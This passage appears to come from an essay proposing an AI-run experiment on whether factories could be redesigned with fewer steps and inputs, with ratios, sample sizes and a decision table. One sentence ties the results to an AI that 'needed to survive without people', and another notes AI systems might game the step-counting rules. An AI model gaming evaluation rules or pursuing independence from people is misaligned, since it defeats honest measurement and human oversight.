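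A study of simplicity would be less speculative, because the product already exists and engineers can test the result. For each product in a random sample, the organizers would fix its performance, the rate of production, the starting materials and the rules for counting. AI systems would then design three processes:

1. the cheapest one, starting from scratch with known methods
2. the one with the fewest distinct inputs, using known methods at any cost
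3. the one with the fewest distinct inputs, using any new method that the AI can demonstrate

Distinct inputs would include the machines and whatever it takes to make them, so that nobody could win by moving complexity into a supplier's factory. The organizers would also count the steps in every design. The counts for the existing factory and the cheapest design give the history ratio, which should be close to 1 on the form-only view and well above 1 on the accumulation view. The second design also gives the aim ratio, if the design with the fewest inputs is also the shortest. The last design gives only a minimum for the knowledge ratio, because somebody may later invent a simpler one.

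Building the designs is essential, as the minimal cell shows. Hutchison and colleagues based their first design on the biochemical literature and limited tests. It had about as many genes as the cell that eventually worked, but only one of its eight segments could support life, and that one did so poorly. The design omitted 111 genes that the working cell has and included 100 that it lacks, so its gene count was about right only by luck. An earlier estimate of the minimum, based on the genes that two bacteria had in common, was 256. This was much too low because different species can use different genes for the same job. A factory designed around the steps that two rivals share would probably fail for the same reason. NASA's lunar factory never got far enough for anyone to find such mistakes.

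AI systems might also exploit the rules by counting ten operations inside one machine as a single step, or by leaving out cleaning and calibration. A short demonstration wouldn't reveal the wear on the machines or the need for spare parts, so the factory should run until it has replaced its main components. If the AI finds no shorter design, that is only weak evidence for the form-only view, because the AI will have learned from descriptions of existing factories and may repeat their unnecessary steps.

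### How large a cut would be decisive

The sample has to be random, because prize-winning redesigns are exceptional. It can be fairly small. If the ratios for individual products typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.5, testing 30 products would give the average to within about 16%. That is enough to tell a ratio of 1.2 from 2, but not 1 from 1.1.

| Average cut in steps | With the cheapest new design | Only with the simplest known design |
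|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.2-fold | The form-only view is right for practical purposes | Industry is already about as simple as known methods allow |
| Twofold | Half of today's steps are leftovers | Half of the steps are there to save money |
| Tenfold | Nine-tenths are leftovers, and competition has hardly removed any | Industry could be far simpler at a higher cost |

The lowest threshold is 1.2 because differences in how people count can easily amount to 20%. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that a third of the steps are leftovers, and each view would be partly right.

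A twofold cut in complexity with the cheapest new designs would refute the form-only view as a description of today's factories, but it wouldn't quite prove that layers had accumulated. As with ibuprofen, the old process might have been the best available until somebody discovered a better one. Researchers would have to check when each method in the new design became available. If most of the savings came from methods that were already known and affordable when the old factories opened, the accumulation view would be correct. If most came from later discoveries, the factories would only be out of date.

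If only the simplest designs gave a tenfold cut in complexity, the result would not be evidence about the role of historical accident. It would still matter a great deal to Cotra and Lee, since an AI that needed to survive without people could choose those designs. A tenfold cut with the cheapest designs would be so surprising that the first check should be whether the missing steps had moved elsewhere.

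The average cut per product can also be a poor guide to how much the whole industrial base would shrink. Suppose ten products each take 30 steps, 20 that they all share and 10 that are unique to each product. The base then has 20 + 10 × 10, or 120 different steps. Suppose a redesign halves every product to 15 steps. If it removes all the unique steps and 5 shared ones, only 15 steps remain in the base, which shrinks by a factor of 8. If it removes 15 shared steps instead, 105 remain, and the base shrinks by a factor of only 1.14. The test should therefore also count how many different steps the whole sample needs before and after the redesign.
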